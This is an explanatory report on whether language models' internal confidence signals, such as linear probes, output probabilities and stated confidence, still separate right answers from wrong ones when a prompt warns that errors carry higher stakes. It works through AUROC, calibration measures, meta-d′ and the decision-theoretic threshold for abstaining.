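# Do AI Systems' Internal Monitoring Signals Track Accuracy When the Stakes Change?

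## The question and the background it needs

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their wrong answers often read just like their right ones, so researchers have looked inside the models for signs of how likely an answer is to be correct. This report asks whether those signs still track accuracy when a mistake would have worse consequences.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Kazakhstan, once after the line "Just a practice problem, no stakes at all." and once after "This is safety-critical. Errors have consequences." The right answer is Astana both times, and the tempting mistake is Almaty, the larger city and former capital. The two lines come from *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which used them before school mathematics problems.

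Different text produces different internal numbers, so something inside the model must differ between the two runs. The question is whether that difference is related to the answer's accuracy. The numbers might only reflect the presence of the word "safety-critical". They might also contain something like an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, and that estimate could rise, fall or stay the same. If it fell equally for correct and incorrect answers, the model would look more cautious, but its errors would be no easier to find.

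### From text to activations to probabilities

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector: a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the vector at "capital" can take up something from the sentence before it. The other part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, give one layer as:

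h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The vector at any layer is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. An activation is any intermediate number the model computes, though studies of confidence usually use the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position.

The choice of position matters because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens. The vector at "Kazakhstan" can reflect a warning that came before the question, but not one that comes after it. Only the last token of the prompt has access to the whole prompt. Li and colleagues take their readings there, as do Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. The model has not yet produced an answer at that point, so a signal of correctness found there is a prediction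 of whether the answer will be correct.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the only candidates were Astana, Almaty and Shymkent, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

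### Reading activations, and changing them

Nobody can look at several thousand numbers and see confidence in them. The simplest tool for the job is a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the function that squeezes the total into the range. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. Fitting on labels for right and wrong answers produces a correctness probe, and fitting on labels for high-stakes and low-stakes prompts produces a stakes probe. The two are easy to confuse because they are built the same way. A stakes probe could identify the opening line of the Kazakhstan prompt every time and still carry no information about whether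 "Astana" is correct.

Even a successful probe supports a fairly weak conclusion. Barez and colleagues stress that it shows only that the activation contains the information, which later layers may never use. The probe may also have detected something that only correlates with correctness. If a model does well on geography and badly on sport, a probe that detects geography will predict correct answers without detecting correctness itself. One safeguard is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does almost as well as the first, the first probe's success may come more from its own flexibility than from the activations. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because the activation could contain it in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

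A probe finds only what its maker has labels for. Sparse autoencoders start from the other end. They rest on the idea that a model represents many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so that single numbers take part in several unrelated concepts at once. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

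Each d is a direction from the dictionary, each z is how strongly that direction appears, and training pushes nearly all the z values to zero. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature. To name a feature, they collect the passages where it is strongest and look for what those passages have in common.

Interpretation can go wrong at the naming step. A feature that is strong whenever a model re-examines its work may be responding only to the word "wait". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns more generally that a feature associated with a complex behaviour may capture only language that tends to accompany it. The dictionary is not unique either. According to *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially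 different features.

Probes and features both leave it open whether the model uses what they detect. To test that, researchers intervene. In steering they pick a direction v, add some multiple α of it to the activation while the model is running, and watch what changes in the output:

h_steered = h + αv

The direction can be a probe's weights, or the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. Kumaran and colleagues used the second method to build a confidence direction for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Their two groups were 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured its answer over an option to abstain, and 25 on which it favoured its answer only weakly. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction could not simply be a contrast between right and wrong answers.

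Steering can reveal a cause because the experimenter keeps the prompt the same and only adds a vector to the model's activations. If the model then declines more questions, the vector caused the increase. A correlation between a probe's score and declining doesn't show causation, because a hard topic could both lower the score and make the model decline more often.

Barez and colleagues note, however, that adding a vector may disturb several features at once or produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism, and that a direction found on one task may not carry over to another. Even if separate experiments showed that a confidence direction and a safety warning each influence answers, they would not show that the warning works through the confidence direction. This gap matters for the Kazakhstan case.

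### Three places to read confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in at least three ways. They can train a probe on its activations, take the probability it gives to its chosen answer (output confidence), or ask it how sure it is and record the reply (verbal confidence). The first two are internal signals, and the third is generated text.

Output confidence is the easiest signal to misread, because it measures how likely a particular string of text is to come next. Suppose the model is about to give the right answer but could begin with either "Astana" or "The capital is Astana". The probability is split between the two openings, so "Astana" scores lower even though both give the same answer. For longer answers, researchers multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, and they often correct for length because the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Multiple-choice questions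 avoid most of these problems because the answer is a single digit or letter.

To elicit verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues gave each model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose among ten levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model generates this choice token by token, like any other text. The choice may draw on the internal signals, but it may also follow phrasing habits learned from the training data. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that these measures are not interchangeable, since a model can do well on one and badly on another.

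Researchers' access to a model largely determines which signals they can study. Reading activations requires the model's weights, so nearly all studies of activations use open-weight models. Companies that sell closed models sometimes provide output probabilities, but often do not. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) relied on stated confidence for this reason. They acknowledge that a model's internal probability might fit its decisions better than its stated confidence does.

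### Monitoring and control

A student taking an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers has some sense of which of her answers may be wrong, and she has to decide which questions to leave blank. The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens separated these two activities in a 1990 theory of how people supervise their own memory. They called the first monitoring, which carries information from the task up to a supervising level, and the second control, which carries decisions back down.

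Either can occur without the other. The student may sense which answers are weak and still fill in every box. Or she may skip every chemistry question as a matter of policy, including the ones she would have got right. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, starts from this separation and borrows a procedure from the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith, who had people answer questions and then choose which answers to volunteer. Koriat and Goldsmith measured how well those choices followed accuracy.

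*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) applies the scheme to reasoning models. The lower level consists of the model's attempts at a solution, and the upper level consists of its self-assessments and a learned rule for acting on them. The rule sits outside the model, which points to an ambiguity in the word "monitoring" when researchers apply it to a neural network. A correctness probe, which is also external, shows that the activations contain information that monitoring could use, but not whether any part of the model uses it.

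### Stakes, difficulty and effort

Stakes here are what someone gains or loses by being right or wrong while the question stays the same. Wang and colleagues set them with a points scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ. Only λ changes between prompts. The "safety-critical" line is vaguer because it doesn't specify how bad an error would be. In both setups, the stakes are only words in a prompt, and the model loses nothing when it is wrong.

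Difficulty is separate from stakes, though the two vary together in ordinary data. Kumaran and colleagues estimated difficulty by running GPT-4o on each question 20 times, with the answer options shuffled, and taking the share of correct runs. A study that compared medical questions with pub trivia would vary both stakes and difficulty, and either could cause a drop in a confidence signal. Asking the same question under two framings changes the stakes while keeping the difficulty of the material fixed.

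Effort is harder to separate from stakes. A model may write out more steps whether it is told "Take your time" or warned about consequences, although only the first is an instruction about how to work. If accuracy then rises, the extra steps may fully explain the gain. Li and colleagues treat perceived risk, instructions about effort and the knowledge that someone will score the answer as separate contrasts, each with its own pair of prompts. An instruction to abstain when unsure is different again, because it specifies what to do without stating the consequences of an error.

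Higher stakes also supply no information about the answer. A warning that mistakes matter more does not help a model determine whether Kazakhstan's capital is Astana or Almaty. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about its own scoring rule, which gives the model an incentive by penalizing mistakes more heavily but does not ensure that the model has a sound estimate of its chance of success.

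### Four questions that can have different answers

"Does the signal track accuracy when the stakes change?" bundles several questions together:

- Does the level of the signal change with the stakes?
- Does the signal separate right answers from wrong ones? (Researchers call this discrimination. Calibration, the match between confidence and the share of answers that are right, is a further property.)
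- Does the model use the signal, for instance to decide what to decline?
- Does accuracy change?

Three imaginary models show how the answers can differ. Each gets ten questions, and a correctness probe scores every answer. In the practice version, all three models answer every question, and the probe gives 0.8 to each of their six right answers and 0.6 to each of their four wrong ones. The models then get the same ten questions with the safety-critical line in front.

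Model A's scores all drop by 0.2, but it still answers every question and gets the same six right. Model B's scores stay the same, but it now declines the four questions on which its answer would have scored below 0.7. Model C works through each question at greater length and gets eight right, with all ten of its answers scoring 0.9.

| | Level changes? | Right answers score above wrong ones? | Model uses the signal? | Accuracy changes? |
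|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Yes, down | Yes | No sign of it | No |
| Model B | No | Yes | Apparently | Only among the questions it answers |
| Model C | Yes, up | No | No sign of it | Yes, from six right to eight |

Model B correctly answers all six questions it attempts, up from six of ten, so its accuracy on attempted questions rises but its number of correct answers doesn't. The word "apparently" is needed because Model B's refusals line up with the probe's scores, but something else, such as the topic of the question, might drive both. Steering could help settle whether it does.

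Model C is the most likely to mislead. Two of its ten answers are wrong, and the signal no longer distinguishes them from the eight correct ones. But its average confidence and its accuracy rise together, so anyone comparing the two averages would conclude that the signal had tracked the rise in accuracy.

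## What it means for a signal to track accuracy

Comparing individual answers instead of averages would immediately expose the problem with Model C. Researchers have a standard measure for that comparison, and they use different measures to check whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

A small example shows how the measures work. Suppose a probe gives each answer a doubt score, which is higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. (Reversing a correctness probe's scores would give such a measure.) A model answers ten questions with nothing at stake. Its six right answers score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and its four wrong answers score 4.5, 7, 8 and 9.

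### Ranking right and wrong answers

Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that the wrong one has the higher doubt score, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(D_wrong > D_right) + ½ P(D_wrong = D_right)

Four wrong answers and six right ones make 24 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answers at 7, 8 and 9 score higher than all six right answers, which accounts for 18 pairs. The wrong answer at 4.5 scores higher than only the right answers at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which brings the total to 22 pairs out of 24, or about 0.92. A signal unrelated to accuracy would get 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1.

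The name comes from a graph. An alarm could flag every answer with a doubt score above some cutoff. At a cutoff of 6.5, it would flag three of the four errors and no right answers. At 4.2, it would flag all four errors but also the right answers that scored 5 and 6. The graph plots the share of errors flagged against the share of right answers flagged for every possible cutoff, and the area under the curve equals the chance calculated above.

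Real models score lower than this example. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) asked four open-weight models 5,000 trivia questions and used the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the signal. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemma 2 to 0.85 for the base version of Llama 3. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised Llama's accuracy by 26 points, from 48% to 74%, but Gemma's by only 17 points.

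AUROC also depends on correct labels for the answers. The automated scorer in earlier versions of Cacioli's study often failed to recognize a right answer inside a longer sentence, and it missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. A partial fix closed roughly half the gap to human scoring, which raised Mistral's measured accuracy by 13 points and lowered its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.79. In research on stakes, if a warning makes a model wordier, a scorer with the same fault could change the AUROC by itself.

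### A shift in level or a loss of discrimination

Suppose the safety-critical line is added before the same ten questions, and the model gives the same answers but every doubt score rises by 3. The mean rises from 4.95 to 7.95, but AUROC is still 22/24 because no pair of answers changes its order.

At low stakes, the alarm at 6.5 flagged three answers, all of them errors. It now flags four errors, including the one it used to miss, but also three correct answers. Raising the cutoff to 9.5 would restore the old flags exactly, so the scores have lost no information. But to make that correction, whoever sets the alarm has to know that the scores have risen.

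In another case, the high-stakes scores are 8, 9, 8, 9, 8, 9 for the right answers and 8, 9, 8, 9 for the wrong ones. The mean is higher still, at 8.5. The wrong answer scores higher in six of the 24 pairs, lower in six, and the same in twelve, so AUROC is 0.5 and no cutoff separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

| | Mean doubt | AUROC | Flags with cutoff at 6.5 | Errors among the flags |
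|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 4.95 | 0.92 | 3 | 3 |
| High stakes, every score up by 3 | 7.95 | 0.92 | 7 | 4 |
| High stakes, discrimination lost | 8.50 | 0.50 | 10 | 4 |

A regression can test which of these has happened. Let p be the probability that an answer is right, and let H be 1 at high stakes and 0 at low stakes:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·doubt + β₂·H + β₃·(doubt × H)

The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. β₁ is the slope of those log-odds with respect to doubt at low stakes, and β₁ + β₃ is the slope at high stakes. We can therefore test for a change in discrimination by testing whether the interaction coefficient, β₃, differs from zero.

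For the ten low-stakes answers, the best-fitting β₁ is about −1.12, so each extra point of doubt cuts the odds of a right answer to roughly a third. If every score rises by 3 under high stakes, the slope doesn't change and β₃ is 0, but β₂ is about 3.4 (3 × 1.12) because any given score now goes with a better chance of being right. If discrimination disappears, the high-stakes slope is 0, so β₃ has to be +1.12 to cancel β₁.

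With ten answers per condition, the standard error of that last β₃ is about 1.5, so the test would miss even a complete loss of discrimination. A non-significant interaction from a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that a signal still works.

β₂ changes with accuracy as well as with the signal's level, so the direct way to test for a shift in level is to compare each question's score under the two framings. If high stakes doubled every score, the slope would halve but the scores would stay in the same order, so it makes sense to report AUROC for each condition alongside the regression.

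Psychologists run a similar test with confidence as the outcome. In *Metacognitive bias resulting from trade-off between local and global motion signals*, people judged visual displays under four conditions. They were more confident when they were right, and their confidence also varied with the condition. But the gap in confidence between right and wrong judgments did not differ significantly across conditions (p = 0.52).

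*The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence* compares people's confidence after correct judgments with their confidence after errors. When the evidence was strong but variable, confidence fell in both cases. If people had become worse at telling their right judgments from their wrong ones, confidence after errors should have risen, so the result points to a shift in their overall level of confidence. Researchers could easily run the same check on a doubt signal by plotting it separately for right and wrong answers at each level of stakes.

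### Calibration

Calibration applies only to signals on a probability scale. A doubt score of 7, for example, isn't a probability, so nobody can say whether it is too high. A signal on a probability scale is calibrated if 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level.

The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

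ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated signal has an ECE of 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins, a choice papers rarely justify. They also note that anyone can push ECE toward 0 by giving every answer a confidence score equal to the model's overall accuracy.

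The Brier score avoids the bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p in an answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. The score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize its expected value, so it rewards some discrimination as well as calibration.

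Cacioli gives a hypothetical case in which the less useful model has the better ECE. One model reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time. Another reports 95% on its right answers and 60% on its wrong ones, and is right 80% of the time. The first model has an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The second has a much worse ECE of 0.16 but an AUROC of 1. Its Brier score is also slightly better, at 0.074 against 0.09.

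Splitting the Brier score into parts explains the difference. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the standard decomposition:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a)

The last term depends only on accuracy, a. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, so it is related to discrimination. The terms are 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.09 for the always-90% model and 0.074 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.074 for the other model, whose high resolution makes up for its poor calibration.

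*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite extreme, an imaginary participant who gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. These ratings perfectly separate correct responses from incorrect ones, but the stated probability of being right is far too high for every error.

A change in stakes could produce this kind of split in the doubt scores. Suppose a researcher fits a logistic curve to turn the low-stakes scores into probabilities. The average confidence is 60%, which matches the six right answers in ten. If the researcher applies the same curve to the scores that rose by 3, the average drops to 24%, although the model is still right six times in ten and AUROC hasn't changed. Anyone who abstains below a certain probability, such as one set by the penalty for errors, would need to refit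 the curve.

ECE can hide real differences in measured data as well. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared internal, behavioural and verbal confidence signals, after registering a prediction about which would be best calibrated. Their ECEs were 0.037, 0.043 and 0.036, too close to separate statistically, so the prediction failed. Yet the behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of verbal confidence. (The ECE figures come from somewhat different sets of questions for each signal.)

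A signal can score well on both kinds of measure without assessing the answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated an estimator that used only the difficulty of each question, and it had a perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. Such an estimator would also keep its AUROC when the stakes changed, because the questions would stay the same. Researchers could rule out this explanation by sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether the signal separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

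### When accuracy changes too

The discussion so far assumes that the model gives the same answers at both levels of stakes. In a real experiment, a warning may make the model work longer and get more answers right. Calibration scores can then change even if the signal's values for right and wrong answers are the same as before.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) isolates the effect by imagining two models with the same spread of confidence on right answers and the same spread on wrong ones. Only their accuracy differs. If μ₁ is the average confidence on right answers, μ₀ the average on wrong ones and a the accuracy, then overconfidence is:

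overconfidence = a·μ₁ + (1 − a)·μ₀ − a

A signal might give 0.8 to every right answer and 0.6 to every wrong one, whatever the stakes. At 60% accuracy, average confidence is 72%, so the model is 12 points overconfident. At 80% accuracy, average confidence is 76%, so the model is 4 points underconfident. ECE improves from 0.36 to 0.28, while AUROC stays at 1. If accuracy rose because the stakes were high, researchers who reported only ECE could easily conclude that high stakes had improved the model's self-assessment.

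Similarly, in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, a simulated observer of simple stimuli looked overconfident on a two-choice task even though it had no built-in bias, and more so as its performance fell. When it was only guessing, its average confidence was 75% and its accuracy was 50%.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in a preregistered study of 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

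That average hides large differences between easy and hard questions. On logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, the smallest Llama model reported 89% confidence and got 34% right. On easy science questions, OpenAI's o3 reported 83% confidence and got 98% right. People also tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it falls too little when a task gets harder.

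Since those question sets differ in more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that gives a person's sex and minimum age and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and US life tables supply the actual probability. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34%, while the true figure was 10%. For the 20-year range, their average confidence was 81%, while the true figure was 92%. Some models had probably memorized the tables, but they were still overconfident at 1 year and underconfident at 20 after the researchers removed responses that showed signs of memorization.

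These results concern verbal confidence, and internal signals may behave differently. Michael and colleagues also examined output confidence for three models, but a model that reasons in writing before it answers often states its choice along the way, which distorts the probability of the final answer token. A warning that leads to more written reasoning could therefore change output confidence without changing the information the model has about the question.

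### Separating self-assessment from task performance

AUROC isn't affected by the arithmetic that changes ECE, but it also depends on performance. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study simple judgments, explains why.

Take a two-choice task, such as deciding whether someone has deleted a "the" from a sentence. The theory treats the evidence in each trial as a single number. Trials with a deletion and trials without one form two bell curves along that number line, and the observer answers "deleted" whenever the evidence is above some cutoff. The distance between the centres of the curves, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the observer can do the task:

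d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations. An observer who reports 84% of real deletions and reports a deletion in 16% of intact sentences has a d′ of about 2.

In this account, confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the cutoff. If d′ is 0, answers are right only by chance, and no confidence rating could distinguish them from errors. As d′ grows, more right answers lie far from the cutoff, while errors stay mostly close to it. Confidence then separates the two better and AUROC rises, even though the observer assesses the evidence the same way as before.

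Meta-d′ deals with this by working backwards from the confidence ratings to the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. Dividing meta-d′ by the real d′ gives a ratio that Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency. If the observer above had a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio would be 0.7, meaning 30% of the evidence available for the decision was lost in the confidence ratings.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ matters more than the choice of meta-d′. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on large sets of human data. From the hardest to the easiest condition, AUROC and meta-d′ both rose by more than two standard deviations, while the ratio meta-d′/d′ fell by about 0.2, a slight overcorrection. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect.

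Servajean and Servajean applied the ratio to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium, on the deleted-"the" task and two others. The ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models gave informative but less than ideal confidence ratings. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks while the ratio did not, which suggests AUROC mostly reflected task difficulty.

They also found that stakes can affect d′ itself. In a separate experiment, they told the models that one of the two responses was high-risk. Most comparisons showed no clear change in d′, but for GPT-5 on the deleted-"the" task, d′ differed by 41% between one of the warnings and the neutral prompt. A change that large would make a difference in AUROC between the two prompts hard to interpret on its own.

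Unfortunately, meta-d′ fits few of the questions people ask chatbots, because it needs a task with two possible answers. A question about Kazakhstan's capital has no second bell curve. Cacioli found that forcing such questions into the formula pins the ratio near 1 by construction, and withdrew the results of an earlier version of his study for this reason. He now uses a measure from information theory:

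efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence signal. I is how much of that uncertainty the signal removes. On the trivia questions, log-probability removed 15% to 30% of the uncertainty, depending on the model.

Cacioli then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Accuracy fell for all four models as he raised it. The share of uncertainty removed hardly changed for three of them, but it rose noticeably for the base version of Llama 3.

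## What should change when the stakes rise

Researchers can measure whether a confidence signal changes with the stakes, but to judge whether it should, we need to know what a rational system would do. Here "rational" means only that the system maximizes its average score under the scheme of Wang and colleagues, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −λ for a wrong answer.

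An AI system that can decline to answer has an estimate of the chance that its answer is right, a threshold the estimate must exceed before it answers, and an amount of effort it spends on checking. A larger penalty for wrong answers should raise the threshold and will often change which answers are worth checking, but it is not in itself a reason to change the estimate.

### The threshold for answering

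Let p be the chance that an answer is right. Then:

expected score = p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever p(1 + λ) is greater than λ, which means:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, giving it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 points on average at λ = 1. At λ = 10, it is worth 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the system should abstain. The estimate is still 0.7, but the threshold for answering has risen from 0.5 to about 0.91.

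The threshold rises quickly at first and then levels off. It is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 3, 0.9 at λ = 9 and only 0.99 at λ = 99. When the penalty rises from 9 to 99, a rational system should therefore abstain on additional answers only if it estimates their probability of being correct at between 0.9 and 0.99. If a model has few such answers, a flat abstention rate between those two penalties isn't a failure.

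The rule is much older than language models. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces it to a 1970 result by C. Chow on when a classifier should refuse to classify. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reviews the medical version, in which a doctor should treat a patient when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Setting B to 1 and H to λ gives λ/(1 + λ).

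The same rule can be used in reverse, by choosing the threshold first and deriving the penalty from it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than t confident, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The paper's text has 2, which would put the break-even point at 67%.) The scoring rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives 1 − t for a right answer and deducts t for a wrong one, which also breaks even at t.

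All these versions agree because the threshold depends only on the ratio between the loss from an error and the gain from a right answer. If a right answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, the threshold would still be 0.5. Vague warnings are therefore hard to interpret. "This is very important" could mean only that errors do more harm, or it could mean that right answers are also worth more. Only the first meaning clearly calls for more abstention.

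### Why the estimate should stay where it is

The argument for leaving the estimate alone runs as follows:

1. The estimate is an estimate of the chance that a particular answer to a particular question is right.
2. That chance depends on the question, the answer and the work behind the answer.
3. The estimate should therefore change only if one of those changes, or if new information about them arrives.
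4. A larger penalty changes none of them and brings no such information.

It follows that the same answer should get the same estimate at λ = 1 and at λ = 10.

The claim that a penalty carries no information is the easiest to dispute. An examiner who deducts ten points for a mistake may also write harder questions, and people may reserve their warnings for problems that others have got wrong. A model that lowered its confidence for that reason would be responding to evidence of difficulty rather than to the penalty itself. Experimenters can break this link by pairing every question with every penalty, but nothing in a single prompt shows that they have done so. Moon acknowledges that a stated threshold might shift a model's beliefs. A small drop in confidence is therefore not necessarily irrational, although it would still make a well-calibrated model underconfident on the questions in the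 experiment.

A model's estimate may also reasonably change if a warning leads it to check its reasoning or choose a different answer. The prediction that the estimate will stay stable therefore applies only to readings taken before any extra work, such as those at the last token of the prompt.

Changing the estimate because errors are heavily penalized also counts the penalty twice. The medical threshold assumes that the probability of disease and the value of each outcome are independent, and Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of double counting when the same outcomes help define both. Something similar could happen here. At λ = 10, an answer with a 95% chance of being right is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45. If a system cuts its estimate to 0.85 because of the penalty for a mistake, then applies the threshold of 0.91, it abstains and gives up the 0.45, even though the threshold already accounts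 for the whole penalty.

Philosophers disagree about a related question, whether the stakes can affect what a person knows. The view that they can is called pragmatic encroachment, and Fantl and McGrath distinguish two versions of it. In 2002 they argued that if you know something, any remaining weakness in your grounds for it makes no difference to what you should do. Jason Stanley's 2005 version emphasizes that knowledge depends on the stakes. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) considers a guest with a peanut allergy and gives the critics' reply that learning about the allergy changes only how you should act, not your evidence. Neither side has to say that probabilities change. McGrath, in *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, frames the dispute as whether knowledge can vary with the stakes while the strength of a person's justification stays fixed. If it can, high stakes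 would raise the bar for knowledge much as λ raises the bar for answering.

### The case for a cautious bias

Evolutionary theory supplies a more practical objection. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) argue that a bias can improve decisions when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Smoke alarms, for example, go off for burnt toast because missing a fire would be far worse. People and animals often can't accurately track how likely and how bad each mistake is, and even if they could, the calculation would be slow and error-prone. A built-in tendency to overestimate danger may be faster and use fewer resources.

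This seems to fit language models, which Michael and colleagues found to be overconfident on average. Suppose a model is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 80%. At λ = 3 the threshold is 0.75, so the model answers and loses an average of 0.2 points per answer. A warning that lowered its confidence to 70% would make it abstain and prevent the loss.

Raising the threshold would work just as well as lowering the estimate. Subtracting 0.1 from the estimate and comparing the result with 0.75 gives the same decisions as comparing the original estimate with 0.85. The model is also just as overconfident when nothing is at stake, so it needs a correction that applies all the time, not only when a warning appears.

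McKay and Efferson (2010) make the general version of this reply in *The Subtleties of Error Management*. Unequal costs change how strong a belief someone needs before acting, and this alone can produce lopsided behaviour from accurate beliefs. Their example is a winnower, a machine that blows chaff away from wheat. If losing wheat is the worse mistake, the operator turns down the blower and accepts more chaff. The smoke alarm works the same way, since its makers set a low threshold for smoke. McKay and Efferson accept that biased beliefs can help, but only if something limits the capacity to form accurate ones. Johnson and colleagues largely agree, saying that anyone who could estimate the costs and probabilities accurately could act cautiously without biased beliefs.

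Uncertainty about calibration doesn't justify an extra discount either. If the true chance that an answer is correct is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1, the expected score at λ = 10 is −0.1, the same as for a known chance of 0.9.

The reply has a limit, because a threshold is only as good as the estimate it is applied to. Moon had open-weight models judge their own answers, converted those judgments into probabilities using one set of trivia questions, and applied thresholds to another set. In one test, a threshold of 0.75 let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than abstaining on everything. A cautious bias would have helped in that test, but when the two sets were swapped, the method was already too conservative and the bias would have made it worse.

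A biased estimate is also a problem when someone reuses it for another purpose. A user who loses little from a mistake needs the real 70%, not a figure lowered for someone who would lose a lot. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) similarly criticizes training methods that reward right answers, penalize errors and allow abstention, because they build in a fixed attitude to risk that the model can't later adapt to different users. I expect the same problem in a system that adjusts its confidence estimates to be cautious.

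Abstentions alone can't show which kind of caution a system has, because a lower estimate and a higher threshold lead to the same refusals. The ambiguity is wider in McKay and Efferson's model, where cautious behaviour can increase because the harmful situation seems more likely, because the difference in harm between the possible errors seems larger, or because any such difference seems more likely to exist. A language model that abstains more under a penalty might have lower confidence, or it might only be treating the penalty as more real. Internal signals help because they offer a way to examine the estimate separately.

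### When checking pays

Checking has a cost, whether in time, computing or money. Suppose an answer has a 95% chance of being right, and a check costs 0.05 points. The check leads the system to withdraw half of its errors, but also a tenth of its right answers. If e is the share of errors withdrawn, r the share of right answers withdrawn and k the cost, then:

gain from checking = e(1 − p)λ − rp − k

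The table compares this check with one that withdraws half of the errors and half of the right answers.

| Average score per question | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without checking | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Check withdraws half of errors, a tenth of right answers | 0.78 | 0.555 |
| Check withdraws half of both | 0.40 | 0.175 |

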